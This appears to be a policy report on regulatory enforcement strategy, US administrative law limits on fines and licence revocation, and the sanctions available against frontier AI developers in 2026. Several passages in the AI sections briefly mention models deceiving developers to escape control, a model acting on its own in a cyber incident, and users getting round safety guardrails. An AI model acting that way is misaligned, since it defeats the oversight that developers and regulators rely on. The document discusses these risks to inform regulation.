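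*Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement* (Nielsen and Parker, 2009) uses a survey of 999 large Australian businesses to examine the experience of those that the competition regulator had investigated. It distinguishes tit for tat from a version of responsive regulation in which officials try to persuade the firm that it did wrong and to repair the relationship. The evidence for both was modest. Tit for tat was associated with slightly better compliance behaviour, but not with the improvement in attitudes that the theory predicts. The firms described both the regulator's conduct and their own, so a manager who felt well treated might have described both more favourably.

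The pollution studies are stronger than these surveys because they measure discharges, investments and recorded violations. They are also narrower, since they cover only pollution, and a regulator can measure emissions from a chimney much more easily than it can judge whether nursing home residents receive good care.

### Certain fines from the start

A regulator could instead fine every violation, including the first, in proportion to the harm, whatever the firm's history or attitude. In Harrington's example, where the firm is inspected once every six periods and compliance costs 10, a fine above 60 would persuade it to comply all the time, six times as often as under the watched-group scheme. If detection were certain, a fine just above 10 would be enough. The watched group is useful mainly because the law caps fines or the regulator misses violations.

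The American programme against acid rain comes close to meeting those conditions. Since 1995 it has required power plants to measure their sulphur dioxide continuously and hold an allowance for each ton. Under the 1990 law, a plant without enough allowances automatically owes a penalty of $2,000 for each missing ton, adjusted for inflation, and must make up the shortage the following year. For most of the programme's life, an allowance cost a small fraction of the penalty. Nearly every plant has complied. Inspectors do not need to decide whether a manager is trustworthy, and the EPA has little room to be lenient.

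Violations cost more to measure in most other programmes. Since 2000, California law has required a minimum fine of $3,000 for each serious violation of a water discharge limit. For less serious violations, the mandatory fine generally starts with the fourth in six months, so even this law takes a firm's record into account.

Fixed penalties also make favouritism harder. Carrigan and Harrington note that targeted enforcement can achieve compliance at lower cost, but the discretion it requires exposes the regulator to pressure from interest groups. Inside Climate News reported that the Trump administration dropped a complaint that could have cost the GEO Group more than $4 million. The EPA had accused the company, a major donor to the president's 2024 campaign, of exposing staff at an immigration detention centre to a harmful disinfectant. The donations do not prove why the agency dropped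 the case, but a mandatory fine would have removed the option of dropping it.

But an automatic fine can be based on a wrong measurement. Heyes observes that firms that fear a mistaken fine may cut pollution further than the law requires, or leave the industry. An automatic fine also treats a discharge caused by a broken valve the same as a deliberate one, unless the law distinguishes them. A large fine for every violation can also lead to the deterrence trap, because a small firm may be unable to pay.

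A regulator could combine the two by charging a modest fine for every violation and watching repeat offenders more closely. In Harrington's model, however, fining unwatched firms slightly weakens watched firms' incentive to earn release. Suppose unwatched violators also have to pay 8 when an inspector catches them. They still don't comply, because the expected fine is only 0.8, but it reduces the advantage of release from about 16 to about 15. The model leaves out the effect on other firms. If Shimshack and Ward are right, a fine for one firm's first violation makes its neighbours more careful, and that gain probably outweighs the small loss of leverage. The paper-mill results are therefore a good argument for fining sooner than most responsive regulators do, and the air-pollution results are an argument for increasing the fine when a plant does nothing.

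### Walleys Quarry

The Environment Agency, which regulates landfills in England, escalated its enforcement as far as closure at Walleys Quarry, a landfill close to many homes near Newcastle-under-Lyme in Staffordshire. For years the site's decaying waste gave off hydrogen sulphide, which smells of rotten eggs, and residents complained of headaches, nausea and breathing problems. In 2021 a five-year-old boy with a lung condition won a High Court declaration about what the agency had to do to protect him, but the Court of Appeal later set it aside.

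The agency escalated slowly. It inspected the site frequently and served enforcement notices that required the operator, Walleys Quarry Ltd, to improve how it covered waste and collected gas. In 2024 it issued a suspension notice. On 28 November that year, after more breaches, it ordered the company to permanently stop accepting waste and to start capping the site.

The company appealed, but it went into liquidation at the end of February 2025. A landfill earns money only while it takes in waste, and after it closes it still has the costs of collecting gas and pumping out contaminated water for decades. The official receiver, who handles the affairs of insolvent companies, disclaimed the site and its permit, so the company no longer had to do this work. The Environment Agency then had to use its own powers and public money to control the gas.

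Closure stopped new waste from arriving, which years of notices had not done. But it removed the operator's income just when the largest bills were coming, and those bills would have been lower if the agency had stopped the tipping sooner. English law requires landfill operators to set money aside for closure and aftercare. That protects the public only if the fund covers the full cost and the regulator can still use it when the company no longer exists.

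## Legal and political limits on each sanction

The Environment Agency spent years serving notices on Walleys Quarry before it closed the site. In the United States, federal law would normally require a regulator to give at least one warning first. Other laws limit emergency orders, fines and prosecutions. Since 2024 the Supreme Court and the White House have changed the rules for fines and prosecutions, but the rules on revoking a licence have stayed much the same.

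### A warning before revocation

Under the Administrative Procedure Act (5 U.S.C. § 558(c)), a US federal agency can normally suspend or revoke a licence only after telling the licensee in writing which facts or conduct might justify the action and giving it a chance to show that it complies or to start complying. On the wording of the statute, the agency must do both before it opens proceedings, so the formal charge comes too late to count as the warning. Agencies repeat the requirement in their own rules, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for users of radioactive material. The federal rules for explosives licences require an official to send the firm a "contemplated notice".

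Section 558(c) therefore requires escalation before a licence is revoked, but it does not require a warning before a fine or a criminal referral. It also makes forgiveness partly compulsory, because a firm that corrects the fault in time can usually keep its licence. A firm could exploit this by complying after each warning and then breaking the rules again, like the firm that cheats every other year in the repeated game.

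The exceptions limit that tactic. An agency can skip the warning if the violation was wilful, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. Some appeals courts count careless disregard of the rules as wilful, while others look for gross neglect of a known duty. Under either test, wilfulness is easier to prove against a firm that has already had a letter about the same fault. After its 2008 settlement, McKesson could hardly have claimed that it didn't know it had to report suspicious orders.

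Congress can add to these protections. The 2016 law that made it harder for the DEA to suspend registrations immediately also lets a firm facing an ordinary order to show cause submit a plan to correct its conduct. The DEA must then consider whether to drop or postpone the case.

An agency also cannot remove a licensee by ignoring its renewal application. If the firm applied properly and on time, section 558(c) keeps a licence for a continuing activity in force until the agency decides.

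### When the hearing can come afterwards

The U.S. Constitution forbids the government to take property without due process of law, which usually includes a hearing. In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry, Inc.* (1950), the Supreme Court held that the hearing could follow the seizure of a product. The government had seized shipments of Nutrilite, a dietary supplement, 11 times in about four months. Although nobody claimed that Nutrilite was dangerous, officials objected to its sales booklet, an early version of which credited it with curing or greatly helping ailments from hay fever to deafness.

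The Court reasoned that the officials had found only probable cause to go to court. The Attorney General then chose whether to sue, and the distributor could have a full hearing in that lawsuit. The majority accepted that the seizures could irreparably damage a business, but compared them to an indictment, which can also ruin a reputation before trial.

Justice Jackson's dissent shows the danger of this rule, which is that a firm can lose its customers even if it wins its case. The trial court had found that the government brought cases across the country to harass the distributor and hurt its business before any trial. The majority did not reject that finding, but held that the trial court had no power to review the officials' decision at that stage.

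In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a licence. New York's racing board had suspended a harness racing trainer, John Barchi, for 15 days after a post-race test found a drug in the urine of a horse he trained, although two lie-detector tests supported his claim that he knew nothing about it. The Court held that the board could suspend him without a hearing if it had probable cause to think the horse had been drugged and he had at least been negligent. The board could rely on its own expert's test result.

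But the board also had to give Barchi a prompt hearing afterwards. New York law set no deadline for that hearing and gave the board 30 days after it to decide, so a trainer could serve his whole suspension before he had a chance to clear his name. The Court ruled the suspension unconstitutional for that reason.

In a Massachusetts case the same year, the U.S. Supreme Court held that highway safety justified suspending a driver's licence before a hearing, because the driver could get one promptly afterwards. The fast suspensions that reduced drink-driving deaths depend on this principle.

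A regulator that wants to suspend a licence before a hearing therefore needs people ready to hear the case soon afterwards. The Court set no deadline, and a hearing about a reactor will take longer than one about a urine test. The DEA's usual delay in deciding cases would be hard to defend if the firm had to stop trading throughout. Probable cause is only the constitutional minimum. Congress can require stronger evidence, as it did for the DEA, and a judge can block a suspension if the agency does not show why the danger is urgent.

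### Jury trials for fines

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "Suits at common law" worth more than $20. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court applied it to a $300,000 penalty that the SEC had imposed on hedge-fund manager George Jarkesy in its own proceedings. The Congressional Research Service explains that the type of remedy mattered most. A civil penalty punishes the offender instead of restoring what someone lost, and such punishment was historically left to courts with juries. The SEC's fraud claim also resembled common-law fraud.

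Under the "public rights" exception, Congress can let an agency decide cases in areas such as tax collection, immigration, public benefits and patents, but the Court has never fully defined the exception. In 1977 the Court allowed an agency to fine employers for unsafe workplaces, partly because the employers' safety duties were new and had no common-law equivalent. *Jarkesy* narrowed that precedent without overruling it. Justice Sotomayor warned in her dissent that more than 200 statutes might now be open to challenge.

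Firms soon brought those challenges. Notice & Comment's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* describes cases against the National Labor Relations Board over damages for unfair labour practices, the FDA over fines for adulterated tobacco products, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over an order to a tax company about advertising its service as "free". Its author, Gilbert Orbea, thinks many courts have read *Jarkesy* cautiously, while the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi and some Texas trial courts have stretched it. Orbea's organisation represented former chairs of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and advocacy groups that supported the FCC at the Supreme Court, so he is not neutral. But the FTC case shows that firms are using *Jarkesy* against orders that carry no fine.

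In *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the FCC could keep issuing fines without a jury. The agency had fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million over location data. Such fines do not oblige a firm to pay, because the FCC cannot seize the firm's assets, charge interest on an unpaid fine or hold the unpaid fine against the firm in other proceedings. The Justice Department has five years to sue for the money, and the firm can then demand a jury. The SEC, by contrast, could take its penalties from a person's wages.

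The FCC won, but firms learned that they can ignore its fines until the government sues. Suppose the FCC orders a firm to pay $57 million. If the Justice Department sues in half of such cases and wins 70 per cent of those suits, the expected payment is about $20 million. If the case takes four years and the firm's cost of capital is 10 per cent, that payment is worth about $14 million today. Even with legal costs and bad publicity, the firm has a good reason not to pay straight away.

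Refusing to pay a fine also gives the Justice Department more control over enforcement. The Congressional Research Service notes that the department may decline a case because of limited resources, weak evidence or different priorities. An administration that dislikes a regulator's policy can therefore leave that regulator's fines uncollected without changing the law.

At least 11 other federal statutes have a similar procedure, according to a brief that the Congressional Research Service cites. For example, if a hydropower company refuses to pay a penalty for 60 days, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can sue, and the court considers the facts and the law afresh. But few agencies can rely on the FCC's victory, as The Regulatory Review's *A Small Win for Agency Adjudication* (2026) explains, because under most statutes a court asks only whether enough evidence supports the agency's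 findings, and the firm never gets a new trial.

The table compares five kinds of fine.

| Fine | Who has the last word on the facts | Legal position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SEC, securities fraud | The agency, with limited court review | Unconstitutional without a jury |
| FCC, communications violations | A jury, if the firm refuses to pay | Upheld |
| Energy regulator, hydropower violations | A court, if the firm refuses to pay | Under challenge, but similar to the FCC's |
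| EPA, water pollution, in its own proceedings | The agency, with limited court review | Unsettled |
| Labor Department, farm employers of temporary foreign workers | The agency, with limited court review | Before the Supreme Court |

The EPA's fines for water pollution look vulnerable because the Supreme Court had already held in 1987 that a firm sued for such penalties was entitled to a jury trial on liability. The government can still argue that pollution control falls under the public rights exception. The NRC has less to lose because it fines so little, and the DEA already has to go to court to impose fines.

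The next decision may do more to settle whether agencies can impose civil penalties themselves. The Labor Department fined Sun Valley Orchards, a New Jersey farm, about half a million dollars over workers' living conditions and unpaid wages, and an appeals court ruled against the department. SCOTUSblog's *Department of Labor v. Sun Valley Orchards, LLC* describes the question as whether the Constitution stops Congress from letting the department make the first decision in such cases.

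NPR's *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine* (2026) reported that the justices seemed divided at the hearing on 10 November. When Justice Kagan asked why the government could not always go to court, its lawyer, Sarah Harris, replied that this would be "catastrophic", because limited resources would leave many violations unpunished. The Court has not yet ruled. A narrow decision could rest on the government's special power over immigration and leave the law on pollution fines no clearer.

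### Fewer referrals for unintended violations

Executive Order 14294, which President Trump signed in May 2025, discourages criminal cases over breaches of federal regulations. It reserves prosecution mainly for people who know what a regulation requires and choose to disobey it, causing or risking substantial public harm. It generally discourages prosecuting offences that require no proof of intent. The order also directed agencies to list every regulation they enforce through criminal penalties, with the state of mind each offence requires, and strongly discouraged prosecuting any offence not on the list.

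Agencies also had to publish guidance on when they would refer cases. The NRC's notice uses the same factors as the EPA's. One factor is specialised knowledge, which a reactor engineer will nearly always have, so it will usually favour referral.

The order should also change little for the NRC because the Atomic Energy Act generally makes it a crime to break the agency's regulations only when someone does so wilfully. Prosecutors can also use the general law against false statements to charge someone who lies to the NRC, as they did after Davis-Besse, without relying on a breach of the agency's regulations. The order matters more for the FDA's responsible corporate officer cases, which need no proof of intent.

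There is little evidence so far of the order's effect. The EPA's count of criminal defendants rose in fiscal year 2025, but that year ended less than five months after the order, and many of the cases must have begun before it. Defendants cannot use the order to have their charges dismissed, and a later president can quickly revoke it. The right to a jury is much harder to reverse because it comes from the Constitution.

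### Fining a manager and then prosecuting him

A regulator can fine someone and also refer the case for prosecution. In *Hudson v. United States* (1997), a federal agency had fined three bankers and barred them from banking before prosecutors indicted them for essentially the same conduct. The Constitution forbids punishing someone twice for the same crime, but the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the prosecution because the earlier penalties were civil.

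According to Punch and Jurists' *Hudson v. U.S.*, a civil penalty can count as criminal punishment only on the "clearest proof". That test replaced one from 1989 that was more favourable to defendants. In the 1989 case, the Supreme Court considered a penalty of about $130,000 for false medical claims worth $585, and held that a civil penalty so out of proportion to the government's loss could count as punishment.

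A fine can be punitive enough to give a firm a right to a jury under *Jarkesy* and still count as civil under *Hudson*, so it does not prevent a later prosecution. These results are in some tension but compatible, because the two cases concern different constitutional rights. *Jarkesy* makes the fine harder to impose, but *Hudson* leaves the regulator free to refer the case afterwards. A firm that pays a fine to end the matter therefore needs a separate promise from prosecutors.

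Prosecutors can often use what they learn from a civil case. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the government had sent written questions to a food-supplement company in a civil case over its products. An officer answered for the company, and prosecutors used the answers against company officers in a criminal case. According to LexPlug's *United States v. Kordel*, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed this because the officer had not claimed his right against self-incrimination when he answered.

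The government must not act in bad faith, for example by bringing a civil case only to collect evidence for a prosecution. A company has no right against self-incrimination, so it has to find someone who can answer for it without incriminating themselves. Once a prosecution seems possible, lawyers will advise the managers who know most to say nothing. A regulator that refers cases readily may therefore find out less about what went wrong, which is another reason to reserve referral for lies and concealment.

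### Whether agencies will turn to the licence

Fines have become harder to collect for agencies whose findings of fact used to be final, and unintentional violations have become less likely to be prosecuted. Revocation has hardly changed, so it is now easier to use relative to fines and prosecution. A suspension needs no jury, and the Court in *FCC v. AT&T* stressed that the Seventh Amendment covers only suits over money.

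The ruling also suggests how an agency might use a licence when it cannot collect a fine. The FCC cannot hold an unpaid order against a firm, but it can consider the underlying facts again in a later proceeding, where the firm can dispute them. A regulator could raise the same facts when a licence comes up for renewal, though a court might see this as punishment for refusing to pay. A court that applies *Jarkesy* to orders without fines might also object to an agency revoking a licence in its own proceedings.

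The drug agencies' record gives some idea of what to expect, because even before *Jarkesy* neither the FDA nor the DEA could impose the fines it most needed without going to court. The FDA relied heavily on import alerts against foreign factories. The lack of an easy fine did not push the DEA towards licence sanctions, however, and it sharply cut its immediate suspensions.

A firm that can insist on a jury has less reason to accept a large fine, so agencies are more likely to accept smaller settlements than to revoke more licences. A regulator that can suspend one warehouse or factory still has leverage. The FTC does not license most of the companies it polices, so it has to win in court if a firm refuses to settle.

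## Sanctions available against frontier AI developers in 2026

Neither American nor European Union law generally requires permission to train or release a frontier model, so AI developers, like most of the companies that the FTC polices, have no licence that a regulator could revoke. The European Commission can instead fine a developer and tell it to withdraw a model. California can fine a developer for breaking its own published safety plan. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to take two models away from the public. Members of Congress have since proposed stronger powers, including a licence, but none of the bills had become law by early December.

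### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers companies that supply general-purpose AI models, and has extra rules for the most capable models, which it classes as posing systemic risk. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that the office is meant to use in order.

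Under Article 91, the office can demand documents, such as technical specifications and summaries of the training data. If these are not enough, or a panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model itself. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to obey the rules, to reduce a serious risk or, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

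Before it uses Article 92 or 93, the office can open a "structured dialogue", as the Act calls it, with the developer. If the developer offers to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter, much as an American agency does with a consent order.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, the maximum would be more than €9 billion. Article 101 applies the same limit to withholding information or access, although Christoph gives the limit for those failures as 1 per cent. The Commission must also find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, whereas liability for water pollution in America is strict.

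This is close to an enforcement pyramid, with dialogue at the base and withdrawal at the top. But withdrawal is a limited sanction. A developer that ignored an instruction to withdraw a model would face a capped fine. The instruction also covers only the European market, so the developer could keep selling the model elsewhere.

The Commission has also created something like Harrington's watched group. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others have signed a code of practice for complying with the Act. According to Christoph, the Commission has promised to trust signatories more and to send other companies more requests for information. Meta is the best-known company that has not signed. But a company can stay out of the watched group by signing a document, which is much weaker evidence of compliance than passing an inspection.

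These powers are only four months old, and a fine this early would be unusual. The nearest precedent is the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms. The Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. The Commission is more likely to start with requests for information, which it can send without announcing them. Staffing may also slow the AI Office. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

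### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report the most serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called the law's rules on safety plans the first of their kind in the country. The state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

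California's scheme is close to Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that no state official has to approve a developer's framework. A developer can also weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. A cautious company that promises a great deal therefore risks more fines than one that promises little.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and a later one up to $3 million, so the penalties escalate by only one step. Illinois lawmakers passed a third law, SB 315, in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. It is meant to make developers of the largest models more open and accountable. None of the three laws creates a licence that the state could suspend.

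The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a "critical safety incident" under the California and New York laws generally involves actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. The laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape control. A developer that loses control of a model for an hour and regains it before anyone is hurt may therefore have nothing to report. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, can escalate enforcement over a near miss.

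Federal lawmakers spent much of 2026 trying to override these state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill, the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could displace three state laws on frontier developers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. The main December bills leave stronger state laws in place, which makes the state penalties more likely to last. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in carrying out SB 53 to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

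### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Until then, the Trump administration had mostly dismissed concerns that AI threatened national security. On 2 June the president signed Executive Order 14409, which asked developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) noted that earlier drafts had asked for 90 days of access before release, while the final order asked for 30. The order described the arrangement as voluntary and expressly ruled out a mandatory licence.

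Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable. It did so through an "is-informed" letter, according to Mills (2026) in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. Such a letter notifies one company that it needs a licence to export a particular item, even if no other company does. Mills reports that the department sent the letter after researchers discovered that users could get round the models' safety guardrails.

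Mills describes this as the first time the United States applied export controls directly to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The Biden administration had tried to do so in January 2025 with a general rule on the most advanced models, but its successor dropped the rule before companies had to comply.

An export licence normally matters only for sales abroad, but the controls ended all public access to both models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* does not explain why Americans lost access too. The most likely reason is that a company selling access over the internet cannot reliably tell which customers are foreign. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export under export law.

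The legal basis has a weak point, because the Commerce Department said in older guidance that a company letting foreigners use software on its own servers was not exporting the software. Anthropic's customers use its models this way and never receive the weights. A court might therefore have asked whether a control on weights could apply to those customers.

Export law gives a company few ways to challenge a decision in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of the Commerce Department's export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rules on judicial review and its requirement that an agency warn a company before withdrawing its licence. A company can still argue that a decision violates the Constitution. Defying the decision would be dangerous, since a wilful breach of export controls carries up to 20 years in prison. Export law lets the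 government require licences, impose civil penalties and prosecute, although Congress did not design it to make AI developers safe.

The public was without a Fable model for at most five months. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* (Epoch AI) reported that Anthropic released a new version, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November. The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret. It was still unpublished when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not tell about it, including which models it covered. A developer whose model the government had restricted could not look up the conditions for having the restriction lifted.

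### The effect on OpenAI

On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI announced its next model, GPT-5.6. It had planned to open the model to everyone at once, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" on social media. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

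The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, sees the sanction against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. If it is right, action against one company changed a competitor's behaviour within two weeks, as fines on American paper mills did over a year. The timing fits, but OpenAI was already discussing its models with the government, as the executive order had asked companies to do, and might have agreed to a 12-day delay anyway. Even so, the controls on Anthropic made refusal look much riskier.

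The OpenAI launch fits Ayres and Braithwaite's prediction that regulators seldom need to use their heaviest sanctions. But Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted a third party to watch the regulator. The Center for American Progress accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them, but it objects that one president can decide in secret which models may be sold and on what terms.

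It also points to the administration's other dispute with Anthropic. The company had sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused and declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shuts a company out of defence work much as debarment does. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the courts have split. In August a federal court in California found a parallel designation unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, accepting that Anthropic's influence over its own models was a security risk. During that dispute, other developers could not be sure whether the export controls were a response to dangerous models or to a company the administration disliked, and a sanction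 deters unsafe conduct only if firms think safer conduct would have avoided it.

The administration has kept adding demands. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force on superintelligence has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July, with Trahan as co-lead. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee. The July version covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it imposes greater duties on larger companies.

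The FRONTIER Act would require a "large" developer, one that has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years, to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly independent audit. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need an independent verification organisation to keep checking whether its precautions were good enough. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, the penalty for breaking these rules could be up to $1 million per violation per day. The US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general could enforce the penalties.

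The bill's heavier sanction is an emergency order, which the Secretary of Commerce could use to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident would have to involve a weapon, a crime committed without real human oversight, or a model escaping control.

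A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only on fresh findings. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could also demand a fast hearing, in which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

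These terms would have given Anthropic much better protection than it had in June. The bill also makes such an order the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out another export letter on those grounds, but an official could still give a different reason, such as keeping a model from a foreign army.

A criminal penalty for defying an order avoids the main difficulty in prosecuting executives, which is proving what they knew. An executive who keeps a model running after receiving a written order to stop can hardly claim ignorance.

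The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a licence for verifiers, which check AI models, but not for developers. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have to revoke a verifier's licence if it lost its independence from the industry, if its methods became obsolete or if a model it had checked turned out to be too dangerous. In the last case, the verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. This exception gives verifiers a strong reason to report faults in writing. But if only two or three organisations can do the work, the Under Secretary will hesitate to revoke a licence, just as the FDA hesitates to bar the only factory that makes a drug.

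The July text's threshold of 10²⁶ operations could also miss dangerous models. The Under Secretary could raise it but not lower it. As developers learn to get the same ability from less computing, a model below the threshold could be as dangerous as those the bill covers.

Trahan published a revised version in November, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. The revision leaves stronger state laws in place, whereas the July text would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Hashim and colleagues call the revision the least prescriptive of the three main bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

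### Kill switches, licences and government testers

Representative Ted Lieu and colleagues from both parties proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, also in July, after what OpenAI called an "unprecedented cyber incident", in which one of its models had acted on its own. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that the bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill following OpenAI*, it would generally cover systems built with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. Violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and ignoring an emergency shutdown order up to $20 million a day.

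*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September senators were also negotiating a draft that would give the government power to block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies. The draft would have overridden state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, is the only one of the three main bills with a true licence. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect put the administration's present practice into law. Unlike that practice, a statute would have to state who decides and on what grounds. Independent organisations would check the models, as in the FRONTIER Act.

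However, the licence applies to a release rather than to the company. A regulator that refused it would stop one product, as the FDA does when it rejects a drug, but the developer could still sell its older models. A rule about release may also do little about a dangerous model that a developer uses only internally, for example to write code or do research.

The draft SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would cover developers' internal use of their models. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them internally or for customers. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable if their models harmed outsiders by taking actions that nobody intended.

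The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require people to keep overseeing the work. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Such a limit restricts the activity but leaves the company in business, much as the NRC can restrict a reactor's operation without revoking its licence.

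The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models". The Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most of the other rules would take 18 months to come into force. Until then, the government would have one severe sanction and very little below it, the reverse of Scott's broken pyramid. A Secretary who found a moderate fault could do little more than declare an emergency or ask the company to fix it.

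The table shows the heaviest sanctions under each law or proposal.

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Heaviest sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | Withdrawal or recall from the EU market; fine of 3% of yearly turnover |
| California SB 53 | In force | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
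| US export controls | Used against Anthropic in June 2026 | Refusal of an export licence; prison for wilful breach |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Proposed; since revised | Temporary suspension; $10 million a day for defying it; criminal charges if wilful |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Shutdown; $20 million a day for defying it |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Refusal of a licence to release a model |
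| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Blocked release or emergency halt; civil penalties |

### What the fines would cost a large developer

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is about $185 million a day. California's maximum fine for one violation equals about eight minutes of revenue, and New York's maximum for a repeated violation equals about 23 minutes.

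Daily penalties are only slightly more serious. The FRONTIER Act's $1 million a day for each violation is about 0.5 per cent of Anthropic's daily revenue, and the Kill Switch Act's $2 million a day is about 1 per cent. Under the FRONTIER Act, one violation left uncorrected for a year would cost the company $365 million, or two days' revenue. For the penalty to reach 10 per cent of daily revenue, the government would have to prove 18 or 19 simultaneous violations.

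The same cap could ruin a smaller company. A developer with $60 million in revenue over three years, just enough to count as large under the July bill, earns about $55,000 a day. A fine of $1 million a day would be 18 times its daily revenue. The developer must have spent at least $1 billion on AI to be covered, so it probably has investors who could pay for a while, but it would have far more reason than Anthropic to settle quickly.

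The EU avoids this problem by tying the maximum fine to turnover. Three per cent of a year's turnover equals 11 days' sales for a company of any size if its sales are steady, but Anthropic's are growing quickly. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. At that rate for all of 2025, its turnover would have been $5.6 billion and the maximum fine in 2026 would be $168 million, which is less than one day's sales at the 2026 rate. The faster a company grows, the lower a ceiling based on last year's turnover is relative to what the company can pay.

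Comparing these fines with revenue also understates their burden. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, so it would have to pay any fine out of money raised from investors. A fine of $1 million a day would have increased that loss by about 16 per cent. A company whose investors accept large losses in exchange for growth may still tolerate this expense.

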